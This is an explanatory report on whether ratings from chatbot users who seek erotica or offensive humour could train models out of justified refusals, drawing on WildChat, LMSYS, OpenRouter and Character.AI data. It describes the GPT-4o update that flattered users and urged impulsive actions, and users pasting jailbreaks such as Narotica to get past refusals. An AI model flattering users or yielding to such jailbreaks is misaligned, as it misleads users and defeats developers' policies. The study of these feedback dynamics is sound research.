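# Permissiveness-seeking chatbot users and feedback pressure against refusals

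## What is a refusal, and how could users' feedback weaken it?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests. Their developers train them to do so, partly to stop them from helping with weapons or the sexual abuse of children, and partly to stop them from writing legal material that a company does not want its product to produce, such as pornography. Developers also keep training their models after release, drawing on users' conversations and ratings. The two kinds of training can conflict, because users who have just been refused are unlikely to rate the refusal well.

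Suppose a user asks a chatbot to act out a sexually explicit scene with him. The model declines and proposes a romantic scene without the sex, and he clicks the thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that rating a ChatGPT response allows the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* describes a similar policy, under which the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years. If the rating enters the next training set, it counts as a small piece of evidence that the refusal was a bad reply. One click could therefore influence a later model, though nobody outside the company can trace whether it did.

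### Refusals, justified and excessive

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. The romantic scene counts as one because the user asked for sex and did not get it. Researchers define refusals differently. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies by what each one provided, regardless of whether the model announced a refusal, because models sometimes announce one and then do the task anyway. The model withheld the requested output in 77 percent of cases, complied fully in 17 percent, and supplied a recognizable part in 4 percent. A study that doesn't count partial answers as refusals will report fewer refusals than one that does, even on identical replies.

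Models also give different reasons for refusing. Ethical refusals cite safety or values, while technical refusals cite inability, as when a chatbot cannot open a web page. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a classification of refusals in training data, makes much the same division. Li and colleagues split the reasons more finely. Of the refusals they collected, 70 percent appealed to ethics, 6 percent to the developer's policy and 1 percent to inability, while 23 percent gave no reason. Every prompt in their set was harmful, so inability is probably a more common reason in everyday use. The feedback pressure discussed here falls on ethical refusals, including those that cite policy. A user who marks down a technical refusal is reporting a gap in the product that the developer would presumably like to close. Unexplained refusals mainly make refusals harder to measure. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o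 gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, and a program that searches for moral language would miss these.

A borderline request is one near the limit of what a developer allows, which some chatbots answer and others decline. Sexual role-play and offensive humor are the usual examples. Whether a model should refuse depends on the rules in force. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written standard for its models' behavior, pairs many requests with good and bad replies. It requires a model to refuse when a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. This is a justified refusal, meaning that the stated policy rightly excludes the request.

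An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless or allowed request. OpenAI marks several as errors, including declining to roast a short, balding computer science professor who asked for it, and answering a plain question about what happens during intercourse by saying that the model doesn't generate erotica. Whether the model should do a calculation can depend on the user's stated purpose. It should work out the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but decline if the user adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to build it.

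Explicit erotica about adults is harder to place in this scheme. Under the October 2025 rules, the model declines to write a graphic story about two people having sex on a train and writes a steamy, non-graphic one instead. In the same document, OpenAI reports that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to offer one. The company announced such a mode for ChatGPT that month, then shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and the mode had no launch date, according to a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats altogether. Refusing the explicit role-play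 therefore follows both companies' stated rules, though someone who finds the rules prudish can still dispute the word "rightly". There is no such dispute about sexual content involving children. So whether a fall in refusals is a loss depends heavily on which requests the model no longer refuses.

Permissiveness-seeking users are people who choose a chatbot, or stay with one, because it answers borderline requests. The term excludes someone who asks for a dirty joke once, is refused and goes back to other work. These users are not necessarily criminals. Adults who use a chatbot to write erotica or tasteless jokes break no law in most countries, even if they break a company's terms, and Anthropic lists its ban on sexually explicit content separately from its ban on illegal activity. Some people who look for a lax chatbot do want help with a crime. But Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found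 that sexual content made up about 89 percent of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in *WildChat*, a public log of a million ChatGPT conversations. The figure does not show how much of that content was unlawful.

### From a rating to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then turn it into a polite chatbot with limits on what it will do, through further training called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines this process. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies written by people or existing models. If the examples include polite refusals of requests for bomb instructions, the model learns to refuse such requests politely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and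 the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

People cannot score millions of practice replies by hand, so developers use a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will favor. The usual recipe is to show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model then learns to give each reply a score, r, such that

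P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference between two replies' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one over the other, with equal scores meaning an even chance. If an explicit scene scores one point above a refusal, the predicted chance that a rater picks the scene is about 73 percent, and at two points it is 88 percent. The formula does not include the rater's reasons. Reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring replies, so a refusal tends to last only where some part of the reward favors it over the answer.

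Much then depends on whose preferences are used. In the standard method, the raters are paid annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), describes them as experts trained on guidelines that researchers wrote in advance. Guidelines let a developer build its policy into the ratings, and they keep raters' differing tastes from cancelling each other out. Annotators also have no stake in the request, so if the guidelines call for a refusal, they mark it as the better reply even if they disagree with the rule. The user who wanted the explicit scene did have a stake, and he has probably never seen the guidelines and isn't paid to apply them. A thumbs button also gives him no way to record that a refusal was correct but annoying.

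Han and colleagues see this independence as a reason to learn from users. They argue that annotators are a poor stand-in for users, whose goals and values vary far more. They have a point, and it applies to refusals. A company that listened only to annotators might be slow to find out that its model won't roast a willing professor. A thumbs-down on an over-refusal is a useful correction, but it looks the same in the data as a thumbs-down on a justified refusal.

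Users give explicit feedback on purpose, through thumbs up or down, emoji reactions, or votes between two replies. Developers infer implicit feedback from users' behavior, such as complaining, rephrasing the request, carrying on or leaving. (Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, but they are explicit by the definition here.) Explicit feedback is scarce; users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on roughly one reply in a thousand. Implicit feedback comes with every conversation but is harder to interpret, since a user who leaves after a refusal may be furious or may have accepted it.

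Any of these signals can reach a later model, and OpenAI has described a case. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. The company blamed a combination of several changes and thought that user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* includes a reaction from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI reported no change in refusals, but the episode shows that user ratings have been part of the reward used to train a widely used chatbot.

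The same episode shows a less obvious way for users' feedback to affect a model. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the company gave their approval more weight than the unease of some expert testers. When a developer chooses between candidate models this way, users have influence even if no ratings enter the training data. Developers can also use conversations directly as example replies for supervised fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues did to make their own chatbot from WildChat. From here on, "retraining" means any later round of training that uses logs or feedback from a deployed model.

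User feedback could gradually train a model to stop making a refusal that the written policy still requires. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents its rules as a target and concedes that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with them. The company says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

### Four claims in a chain

The concern about permissiveness-seeking users joins four claims, and each could be true or false.

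1. Permissive behavior attracts these users. This would be false if people chose chatbots for price, quality or habit and hardly noticed how often they refuse.
2. These users supply a large share of the logs and the feedback. A small group can fill much of a log if its members are heavy users, the few people who produce a large share of the conversations. A large group can also matter little, if its members rarely rate anything and the developer uses only ratings.
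3. Their feedback marks refusals down. This would be false if they treated a refusal about as they treat any other reply.
4. Retraining on that feedback weakens refusals, which attracts more of these users. This would be false if other parts of the reward outweighed the feedback, or if users didn't notice the change.

The third claim can be true even if no one clicks thumbs-down. The system that Han and colleagues built treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, so a refusal that users ignore still counts as worse than an answer that someone gave a heart.

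Self-selection is the process by which a chatbot's behavior determines who uses it, and therefore whose data its developer collects. It enters the chain at the first claim and again at the end of the fourth, where it would close the loop. It can also reduce the pressure against refusals, because a strict chatbot may drive away people who would have rated it poorly, leaving its developer with fewer complaints. Determining whether the loop grows or settles over many rounds would require a model of repeated retraining.

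The third and fourth claims could hold for users in general without the first, though, because ordinary users may dislike refusals too. Meta's chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, yet Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals, since users tend not to react positively to a refusal even when it is appropriate. Part of the reason may be that the person who rates a refusal is the person who made the request. People who are glad that ChatGPT won't write pornography don't usually ask it for pornography, so they rarely rate those refusals. Ratings on erotic requests come mostly from people who wanted erotica, even if none of them chose the chatbot for that reason.

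An example with invented numbers separates this general dislike from the effect of self-selection. Let q be the share of rated refusals that go to permissiveness-seeking users, s the rate at which those users mark refusals down, and o the rate for everyone else. The overall rate for refusals is qs + (1 − q)o. Suppose s is 80 percent, o is 60 percent, and all users mark down ordinary answers 20 percent of the time. If permissive behavior attracts enough new users to raise q from 10 to 50 percent, the overall rate for refusals rises from 62 to 70 percent. The gap between refusals and ordinary answers was already 42 points, and the new users widen it by 8.

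If o is instead 20 percent, ordinary users mind a refusal no more than any other reply. The same influx then raises the overall rate from 26 to 50 percent, and the gap between refusals and answers grows from 6 points to 30. Permissiveness-seeking users account for all of this pressure. With o at 60 percent, ratings would still count heavily against refusing even if the developer turned all of those users away.

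## How much of the public chat logs is sexual role-play or other borderline requests?

Several teams have counted the sexual content in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public logs of about a million conversations each, and their figures range from about 3 to 12 percent. The figures differ partly because some teams counted messages and others counted whole conversations, and partly because teams differed on whether to include requests the chatbot refused. Nobody has a comparable figure for offensive humor. A few very active users also wrote much of the sexual material, so the percentage of users who wrote it may differ from the percentage of conversations that contain it.

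### Two free websites

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access to two chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. They hosted both on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree to the collection of their data and then, in a second box, to its publication. From April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About three quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5, partly because the budget for GPT-4 was exhausted from July to October 2023.

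Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recorded the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from April to August 2023 on their website for trying out and comparing models. Visitors could talk to a single model or, in the site's Chatbot Arena, put a question to two models side by side. The site offered 25 models, free and without registration, and visitors came from 210,479 IP addresses. Nearly half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, an open model from the same group.

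Both logs date from 2023 and early 2024, and their models are long out of date. But Zhao's team kept its service running, and a later WildChat release holds about 4.7 million conversations, with models up to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) analyzed the English part of that release in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*.

Neither site drew a random sample of chatbot users. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires registration, and that links to the service spread on Reddit, where particular communities may have picked it up. The LMSYS site's operators say most of its users were hobbyists and researchers trying the latest models. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic researchers sorted both logs by topic with the company's own analysis tool and found that they differed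 significantly from conversations on Claude.ai. The shares below are therefore a better guide to what a developer could expect to collect from a free, anonymous chatbot than to what OpenAI or Anthropic has in its own logs, for which they are a poor guide.

### What the automatic flags caught

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, an open-source classifier of toxic text, on every message in WildChat. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 percent of user turns (single messages from users), and Detoxify flagged 8.12 percent. At least one of the two flagged 10.46 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. The team read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were flagged correctly, which means each tool missed many messages that the other caught.

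Sexual messages made up 89 percent of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, or about 5.4 percent of all user turns. Violence and harassment each accounted for less than 1 percent of turns.

OpenAI's tool also flagged 5.18 percent of the chatbots' messages. In April and May 2023, the rate was higher for the chatbots than for the users. After June, it fell sharply and stayed below the users' rate, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27. The model writes half of every log, so the amount of explicit text in a log depends on how strict the model was as well as on what people asked for.

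The best-known LMSYS figure counts conversations rather than user turns. Zheng and colleagues classed a conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's tool flagged any message in it, by the user or the model. That gave 54,427 conversations, or about 5 percent. Of these, 33,968 had a flag for sexual content, which is 3.4 percent of the whole log. Because one flagged message is enough to count a whole conversation, the LMSYS rate is further below WildChat's 6 percent of user turns than the 5 percent figure implies. Zhao and colleagues compared the two logs in the same unit by running OpenAI's tool on a random thousand LMSYS conversations. It flagged 3.08 percent of user turns, about half the WildChat rate.

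The LMSYS rate also varied widely by model. Users' messages were flagged in 3.2 percent of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the most used model, 5.0 percent of those with GPT-4, and 23 percent of those with Vicuna-33B, a larger version of Vicuna. Much of the difference could have come from a handful of people sending the same prompts repeatedly, because Zheng and colleagues left duplicate conversations in the count. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that people with sexual requests had found the model that would answer them.

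The 5 percent figure is probably too low. Zheng and colleagues print examples that OpenAI's tool missed, including a plain request for help with an erotic story. They also sorted prompts by topic without using the tool. They took users' prompts from 100,000 random English conversations, dropped the very short and very long ones, and had a program sort the rest into 20 groups of similar prompts. GPT-4 then titled each group based on the hundred prompts nearest its center.

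The team called three of the 20 groups unsafe. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* (2023) describes them as requests for erotic stories, sexual fantasies and role-play, and talk about toxic behavior involving various identities. Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics*, a short summary of the same research, gives their shares as 5.7, 3.9 and 2.7 percent, respectively. The "nearly 10%" in the Hi-Network headline is the sum of the two sexual groups.

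That headline is about people, but the groups contain prompts, so someone who plays out a scene over thirty messages can add thirty prompts to the total. The sorting can also inflate the figure, because it puts every prompt into some group, however poor the fit. The length limit of 1,536 characters (very roughly 280 words) lowers the figure, because people who want fiction often write at length. In the later WildChat release, a quarter of the story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues found were longer than 309 words.

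The 3.9 percent is still the closest thing to a published figure for sexual role-play specifically. *Clio* also reports that when Anthropic researchers sorted the LMSYS log with their own tool, they found a large group, which they titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

### Counting what users asked for

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified conversations by what the user was asking for, whereas a moderation tool judges the text of a message. They took the 573,453 English conversations in the first WildChat release and set aside those with terms such as "python" or "cover letter", which suggest some other task. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and asked whether the user wanted fiction, fan fiction or sexually explicit material. They told the model to apply the explicit label even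 if the chatbot had not gone along with the request, so the result measures demand for explicit material rather than how often the chatbot produced it.

The model labeled 195,271 conversations, or 34 percent, as fiction and 57,724, or 10 percent, as explicit. About nine tenths of the explicit conversations were also fiction, but only 27 percent of the fiction was explicit. Most of the fiction in WildChat is not borderline, so the 34 percent is not the share of borderline requests.

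To check the labels, all three authors read the same 300 random conversations and compared their consensus with the model's answers. For explicit content the model had a precision of 0.84, meaning that 84 percent of the conversations it called explicit really were. Its recall was 0.69, meaning that it found 69 percent of the conversations that the authors considered explicit. It missed more than it wrongly included, so the true share is probably higher than the measured one:

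true share = measured share × precision / recall = 10.1% × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 12%

Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms and leaves about 8.5 percent. Dividing by the recall adds back the explicit conversations that the model missed.

The correction depends on recall, the share of explicit conversations the model caught, which was estimated from very few cases. If 12 percent is right, a random sample of 300 conversations contains only about 37 explicit ones. The true recall could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.82, and that uncertainty alone would put the explicit share between 10 and 16 percent.

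In 2024, reporters at *The Washington Post* found a lower share in the same log, with 7 percent of conversations seeking sexual content, according to VICE's *People Mostly Use AI for Homework Help and Erotic Fiction*. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that the *Post* sorted a random sample of 458 queries into categories. If the 7 percent comes from that sample, it represents about 32 queries, and sampling error alone gives a range of 5 to 10 percent. The definitions may also differ, because Gupta and colleagues counted heavy innuendo as explicit. VICE describes the *Post*'s pool as nearly 200,000 English conversations, well under half of what WildChat contains, so the two counts don't cover the same material.

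Results from the later release are similar. Deshmukh and colleagues used a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, to label single English prompts of at least 20 words, and it marked 8.5 percent as explicit. In a check on 100 prompts, its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.97, so the same correction lowers the figure only slightly, to about 7.9 percent. Among prompts asking for a story, 43.5 percent were explicit. Most story prompts asked for ordinary prose, and far fewer asked for role-play or scripts. However, the 20-word minimum would exclude a lot of role-play, since a player's next line is often only a few words long.

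Deshmukh and colleagues also found many explicit prompts in the part of WildChat that its creators had labeled non-toxic, so a developer who removes every flagged conversation before training will still train on some erotica.

### A few hundred people

Gupta and colleagues found that 2 percent of users produced more than 80 percent of the conversations in the fiction part of WildChat. WildChat has no accounts, and one person may appear under several internet addresses, so they had to estimate which conversations came from the same user. They merged addresses from the same state or region when the opening prompts were nearly identical, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. Two percent of that is about 200 people, who would have held more than 156,000 conversations, or nearly 800 each.

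The most prolific of these users started the same or nearly the same story thousands of times over several months. In the story, which is fan fiction about the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a character unexpectedly goes into labor. Conversations about the game make up 11.5 percent of the fiction and close to 4 percent of all English conversations in the log. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the game dropped far down the list of popular subjects.

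Fiction as a whole dropped too, from 34 percent of conversations to 7.1 percent. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, had found the same pattern in smaller samples. Story writing was the most common task in a plain random sample of WildChat, but requests for explanations were the most common in a sample with one conversation per address.

Gupta and colleagues give no such figure for explicit requests. If these fell in the same proportion as fiction, their share would drop from 10 percent to about 2 percent, but the drop may well be smaller. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label the sensitive topics in 5,000 English conversations, one per address. Their table lists sexual and erotic content below hobbies and habits (8.7 percent) and above health care (4.1 percent). The table seems to run from the most common topic to the least, so the share for sexual content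 is probably between those two figures. Their category may be broader than requests for explicit material, and an address does not always correspond to one person. Still, sexual requests seem to have depended less on a few heavy users than fiction in general did.

Whether the per-conversation or per-user figure is more useful depends on the question. For a developer who trains on raw logs, the relevant figure is the share of conversations, 10 or 12 percent, because a user with 800 conversations has 800 times the weight of a user with one. If the training procedure weights text by length, long conversations count for still more. Zhao and colleagues trained a chatbot on the first few months of raw WildChat data, and it was particularly good at role-play and coding. They did not test whether the heavy users were responsible.

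Developers can reduce this weight by limiting how many conversations they take from one account or by discarding near-duplicates. Discarding near-duplicates alone would remove a lot, because 69 percent of the heaviest fiction users' conversations opened with a repeated or nearly repeated prompt, and 85 percent did among the top ten users. Such cleaning would move the mix towards the per-user figures.

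A claim about people, such as "one in ten chatbot users wants erotica", needs the per-user figures, and even these are easy to misread. The 7.1 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation from a randomly chosen user is fiction. A user who asks for a story in one of every ten conversations counts as only a tenth of a user in that figure, so the share of users who have ever asked for one must be higher than 7.1 percent.

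Neither kind of figure shows who supplies the feedback. WildChat contains transcripts, times, rough locations and browser details but no user ratings, and Zheng and colleagues left their users' votes out of the LMSYS release. Heavy users may rate replies constantly or never. Neither log is therefore enough to calculate q from the earlier example, the share of rated refusals that go to permissiveness-seeking users.

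Both logs may also overstate how much of chatbot use comes from a few heavy users. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found heavy users more prominent in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A free service with no login and looser usage limits than a regular ChatGPT account suits someone who wants to run the same story thousands of times.

### Jokes and motives

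Offensive humor is the other standard example of a borderline request, but none of these counts has a category for it. OpenAI's tool sorted text into sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. It might flag a roast of a bald professor as harassment and a racist joke as hate, but it would probably not flag a tasteless joke about a funeral. In WildChat the tool flagged 0.70 percent of user turns for harassment and 0.14 percent for hate, but those turns include sincere abuse, and the tool misses some jokes. In the LMSYS log, it missed a mock line of computer code built on a racist comparison. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped "body humor" with sexual and fetish content, so their explicit share includes some jokes that aren't sexual. Nobody seems to have read a sample of conversations specifically for humor, which would be needed to count these requests.

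The labels also don't record why people wrote their messages, and permissiveness-seeking users are defined by their reason for choosing a chatbot. On the LMSYS site, a hobbyist might send an erotic prompt to two models just to see which of them refuses, and the tool would flag it the same way as a prompt from someone who had come for the erotica. Some WildChat users pasted in ready-made prompts from social media that were meant to get around refusals. This suggests they expected to be refused and wanted an answer anyway, though people who test chatbots for fun use such prompts too.

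Even heavy users with explicit requests may have picked WildChat simply because it was free, gave access to GPT-4, and required no OpenAI account. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some users had little money or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and that others wanted to test the model's limits. About 16 percent of the IP addresses in the log were in Russia and 10 percent in China. A user in Moscow who wrote erotica on WildChat every night might have used ChatGPT itself if he could have opened an account.

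## Do people who want fewer refusals gather around chatbots that refuse less?

They probably do to some extent, although the evidence is indirect. Role-play makes up about half of the traffic to freely downloadable models on one large marketplace, but a tiny share of conversations on Claude, whose developer forbids erotic chats. However, the services with the most role-play also tend to be cheap, anonymous or built for role-play, and any of these could attract the same people. A proper test would follow the same users as a chatbot became stricter or more lenient, and nobody seems to have published one.

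### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

If strict rules keep permissiveness-seeking users away, the big commercial services should contain much less sexual role-play than WildChat did. The companies report very low figures. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI classified 0.4 percent of sampled ChatGPT messages as games and role-play and 1.9 percent as relationships and personal reflection.

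OpenAI's sample excluded people who had opted out of training, logged-out users, banned accounts, and users who gave their age as under 18. Some of these exclusions probably lower the share of sexual requests. People who write erotica have an obvious reason to opt out or stay logged out, and OpenAI may have banned some accounts for such requests. Excluding people who opted out matters less for the question of feedback pressure, because their conversations mostly stay out of the training data unless they rate a reply.

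Gupta and colleagues doubt the companies' categories because recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic never mention erotic content, although journalists and researchers have documented plenty of it. They suspect that the companies put it under a broad heading such as content creation, and note that neither has much financial reason to disclose it. An erotic story could easily be counted as writing instead of role-play, in which case the 0.4 percent figure would not include it.

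For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from free and paid Claude.ai accounts over 13 days in April 2025 and had a small Claude model label them. Less than 0.1 percent involved romantic or sexual role-play. Anthropic says this reflects Claude's training, which discourages such conversations.

However, Anthropic counted narrowly. It first removed content creation, which includes stories that a user asks Claude to write, and then dropped any role-play in which the user sent fewer than four messages. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the first filter came from testing its categories on WildChat. Requests for content, including fiction, made up a large part of that sample, and Anthropic decided that these weren't emotional conversations.

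The share of explicit conversations is 10 percent in WildChat and 0.1 percent in Anthropic's data, a hundredfold difference, but Anthropic's filters could account for much of it. If its fiction filter had removed every explicit WildChat conversation that was also fiction, 5,493 would remain, or about 1 percent of the English log. The filter would have removed fewer than that, because Gupta and colleagues counted interactive role-play as fiction and Anthropic did not. The four-message minimum would reduce the number further, since about 59 percent of all WildChat conversations stop after a single exchange. A real difference probably remains, but its size is unknown.

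Heavy users are hard to see in Anthropic's data too. The company found at most 1.15 conversations per user in any of its emotional categories and concluded that its results didn't come from just a few people. This doesn't rule out heavy users, as the company acknowledges. A small random sample of conversations from a huge service will rarely include the same person twice, even someone who talks to Claude every night.

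### The same models without a login

WildChat used models from the same families as ChatGPT did at the time. So if WildChat really had more sexual material than ChatGPT, the models' behavior can't explain all of the excess. Part of it most likely arose because WildChat was free and anonymous and didn't require an account.

But the models may have behaved differently in the two places. Zhao's team used OpenAI's API, the paid connection that lets programmers build a model into their own software, while ChatGPT adds OpenAI's instructions and checks. WildChat might therefore have answered requests that ChatGPT refused. The access conditions explain some of the gap, and more lenient behavior may explain some too.

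Comparing the two sides requires the same measure for both, and OpenAI's topic labels don't provide one. The nearest substitute is ShareGPT, a collection of about 94,000 ChatGPT conversations that users made public. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.16 percent of user turns in ShareGPT and 6.05 percent in WildChat, almost 40 times the rate.

A newer collection gives a very different ratio. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from public share links on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, with ChatGPT supplying 82 percent of the exchanges. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9 percent of the users' messages, so WildChat's rate was only about twice as high.

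People choose which conversations to publish, and few would share a link to their sexual roleplay. Yan and colleagues think this explains the low rates of sexual content in their data. If so, both collections understate how much of it ChatGPT handles, and WildChat's excess is smaller than either ratio implies.

SHARECHAT also allows a comparison between services, but it does not clearly support the idea that strictness keeps these users away. Perplexity, which people mainly use as a search engine, had the lowest rates of flagged user messages. Claude had the highest rate according to one tool, Detoxify, at 5.6 percent. OpenAI's tool flagged 2.7 percent of user messages to Claude, compared with 4.0 percent for the service with the highest rate. The collection has only 946 Claude conversations, so a few users could have produced most of the flags. Both tools also flag insults and threats, which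 have little to do with whether a chatbot writes erotica.

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often WildChat users pasted in seven well-known jailbreaks, which are ready-made prompts for getting around refusals. The 211 people who used one called Narotica tried it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each, and the model gave a flagged reply 62 percent of the time. Do Anything Now, a general-purpose jailbreak, had more users (531), but they tried it about four times each and got a flagged reply 16 percent of the time.

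The Narotica users come closest to being confirmed permissiveness-seeking users in the log. They expected a refusal, had a method that usually avoided it, and kept using that method. Even if nobody used more than one of the seven prompts, they numbered only about 1,300, well under 1 percent of the addresses in WildChat. The chatbot they had settled on refused by default, but its refusals were easy to get around, so a model's official strictness may matter less to such users than how easily they can get around it.

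### Role-play on open-weight models

OpenRouter is a marketplace where one account gives access to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Its customers can switch models without signing up anywhere new, which removes one of the differences that spoil the comparison between WildChat and ChatGPT. In December 2025, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, published an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

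They found that role-play accounted for about 52 percent of the tokens handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Programming came second with 15 to 20 percent. On Claude, programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of tokens, and role-play made up very little. On the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds.

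Aubakirova and colleagues don't state the role-play share for closed models as a group, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. In late 2025, open models handled about a third of all tokens, while closed models handled 42 percent of the role-play and open models the other 58. Role-play's share of closed-model tokens was therefore about

(1/3 × 0.52 × 42/58) / (2/3) ≈ 0.19

The 19 percent figure is the closed models' role-play divided by their total traffic, with both measured as shares of all traffic. The closed models' role-play was estimated by scaling the open models' role-play. The figure is approximate because the inputs come from slightly different weeks, but role-play still made up nearly three times as large a share of traffic on open models as on closed ones.

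Most of this role-play may not have been borderline. Nearly 60 percent of the role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games and 15 percent as adult content. The adult share could easily be too low, because OpenRouter classified only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which in a role-play app may describe the character and include none of the scene. OpenRouter also classified prompts only from customers who had agreed to it in return for a discount, and people with embarrassing prompts may have declined.

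Counting tokens overstates the number of people involved. A chat program normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new message, so the earlier parts of a long scene are counted many times. Many of OpenRouter's customers are developers who build apps for others. When the maker of a companion app switches to a cheaper model, all its users' traffic moves too, although the users didn't choose the new model.

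Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the popularity of open models for role-play partly to their lighter content filters. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. Kireyev (2026) points out in *RAW*, a study of how refusals affect users, that switching providers changes capability, style, speed and cost along with refusals. Price matters for role-play, which is priced at or below OpenRouter's median of 73 cents per million tokens. Openness alone doesn't make role-play a model's main use either, since Alibaba's Qwen models are open and their largest use was programming, at 40 to 60 percent of tokens.

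A change in access can quickly alter what people use a company's models for. For most of 2025, programming often made up more than 80 percent of the traffic of xAI, the company behind Grok. In late November, xAI made a model free through some consumer apps, and the shares of role-play and academic work rose noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to an influx of people who weren't developers, and they mention no change in how often the model refused.

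Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent by late 2025. Strict models driving role-players away could explain the fall, but so could improvements in open models, which were gaining other kinds of work as well. The shares also don't show whether people switched models or newcomers started on open ones. Strictness alone doesn't easily explain the May figure, because most role-play was then running on the supposedly stricter models.

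The study followed accounts over time but did not group them by what they used the models for. Several groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then partly recovered two or three months after they started. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and come back. If many of them were role-players, this would be good evidence that people try different models to find one that suits them, but it would not show that they were avoiding refusals.

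### Services built for role-play

Some services exist largely for role-play, such as Character.AI, where users chat with characters that other users create. Lee and Joseph (2026) report in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* that in October 2024 it had over 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of more than an hour a day on it. Over half were 24 or younger.

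Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English greetings, the messages characters use to open a conversation. At least a quarter of the characters came from existing fandoms, and common themes included arranged marriages and toxic relationships. The researchers started with the creators on the site's front page and worked outwards through the accounts those creators followed, so they would have missed creators nobody follows. A greeting also shows what its creator hoped would happen in the chat, which may differ from what actually happens.

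Character.AI has restricted sexual replies for years and remained popular, which counts against the idea that these users simply go wherever refusals are rarest. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the site and of Reddit posts about it, found that users complained far more often about too little sexual behavior from the characters than about too much. Many people who want a more permissive chatbot evidently stay with a restrictive one and complain, perhaps because they like its characters. Reddit posts cannot show how many others left, since people who have switched sites have little reason to keep complaining about the old one.

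FlowGPT has looser rules for the people who make its chatbots. For *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues used four accounts to search the site in May 2024 for "NSFW" (not safe for work, the usual tag for sexual or violent material). They kept the 376 English chatbots that had the tag and at least 1,000 conversations. FlowGPT's owners had not designed the site for such content, but these chatbots averaged about 70,000 conversations each, or 26 million altogether.

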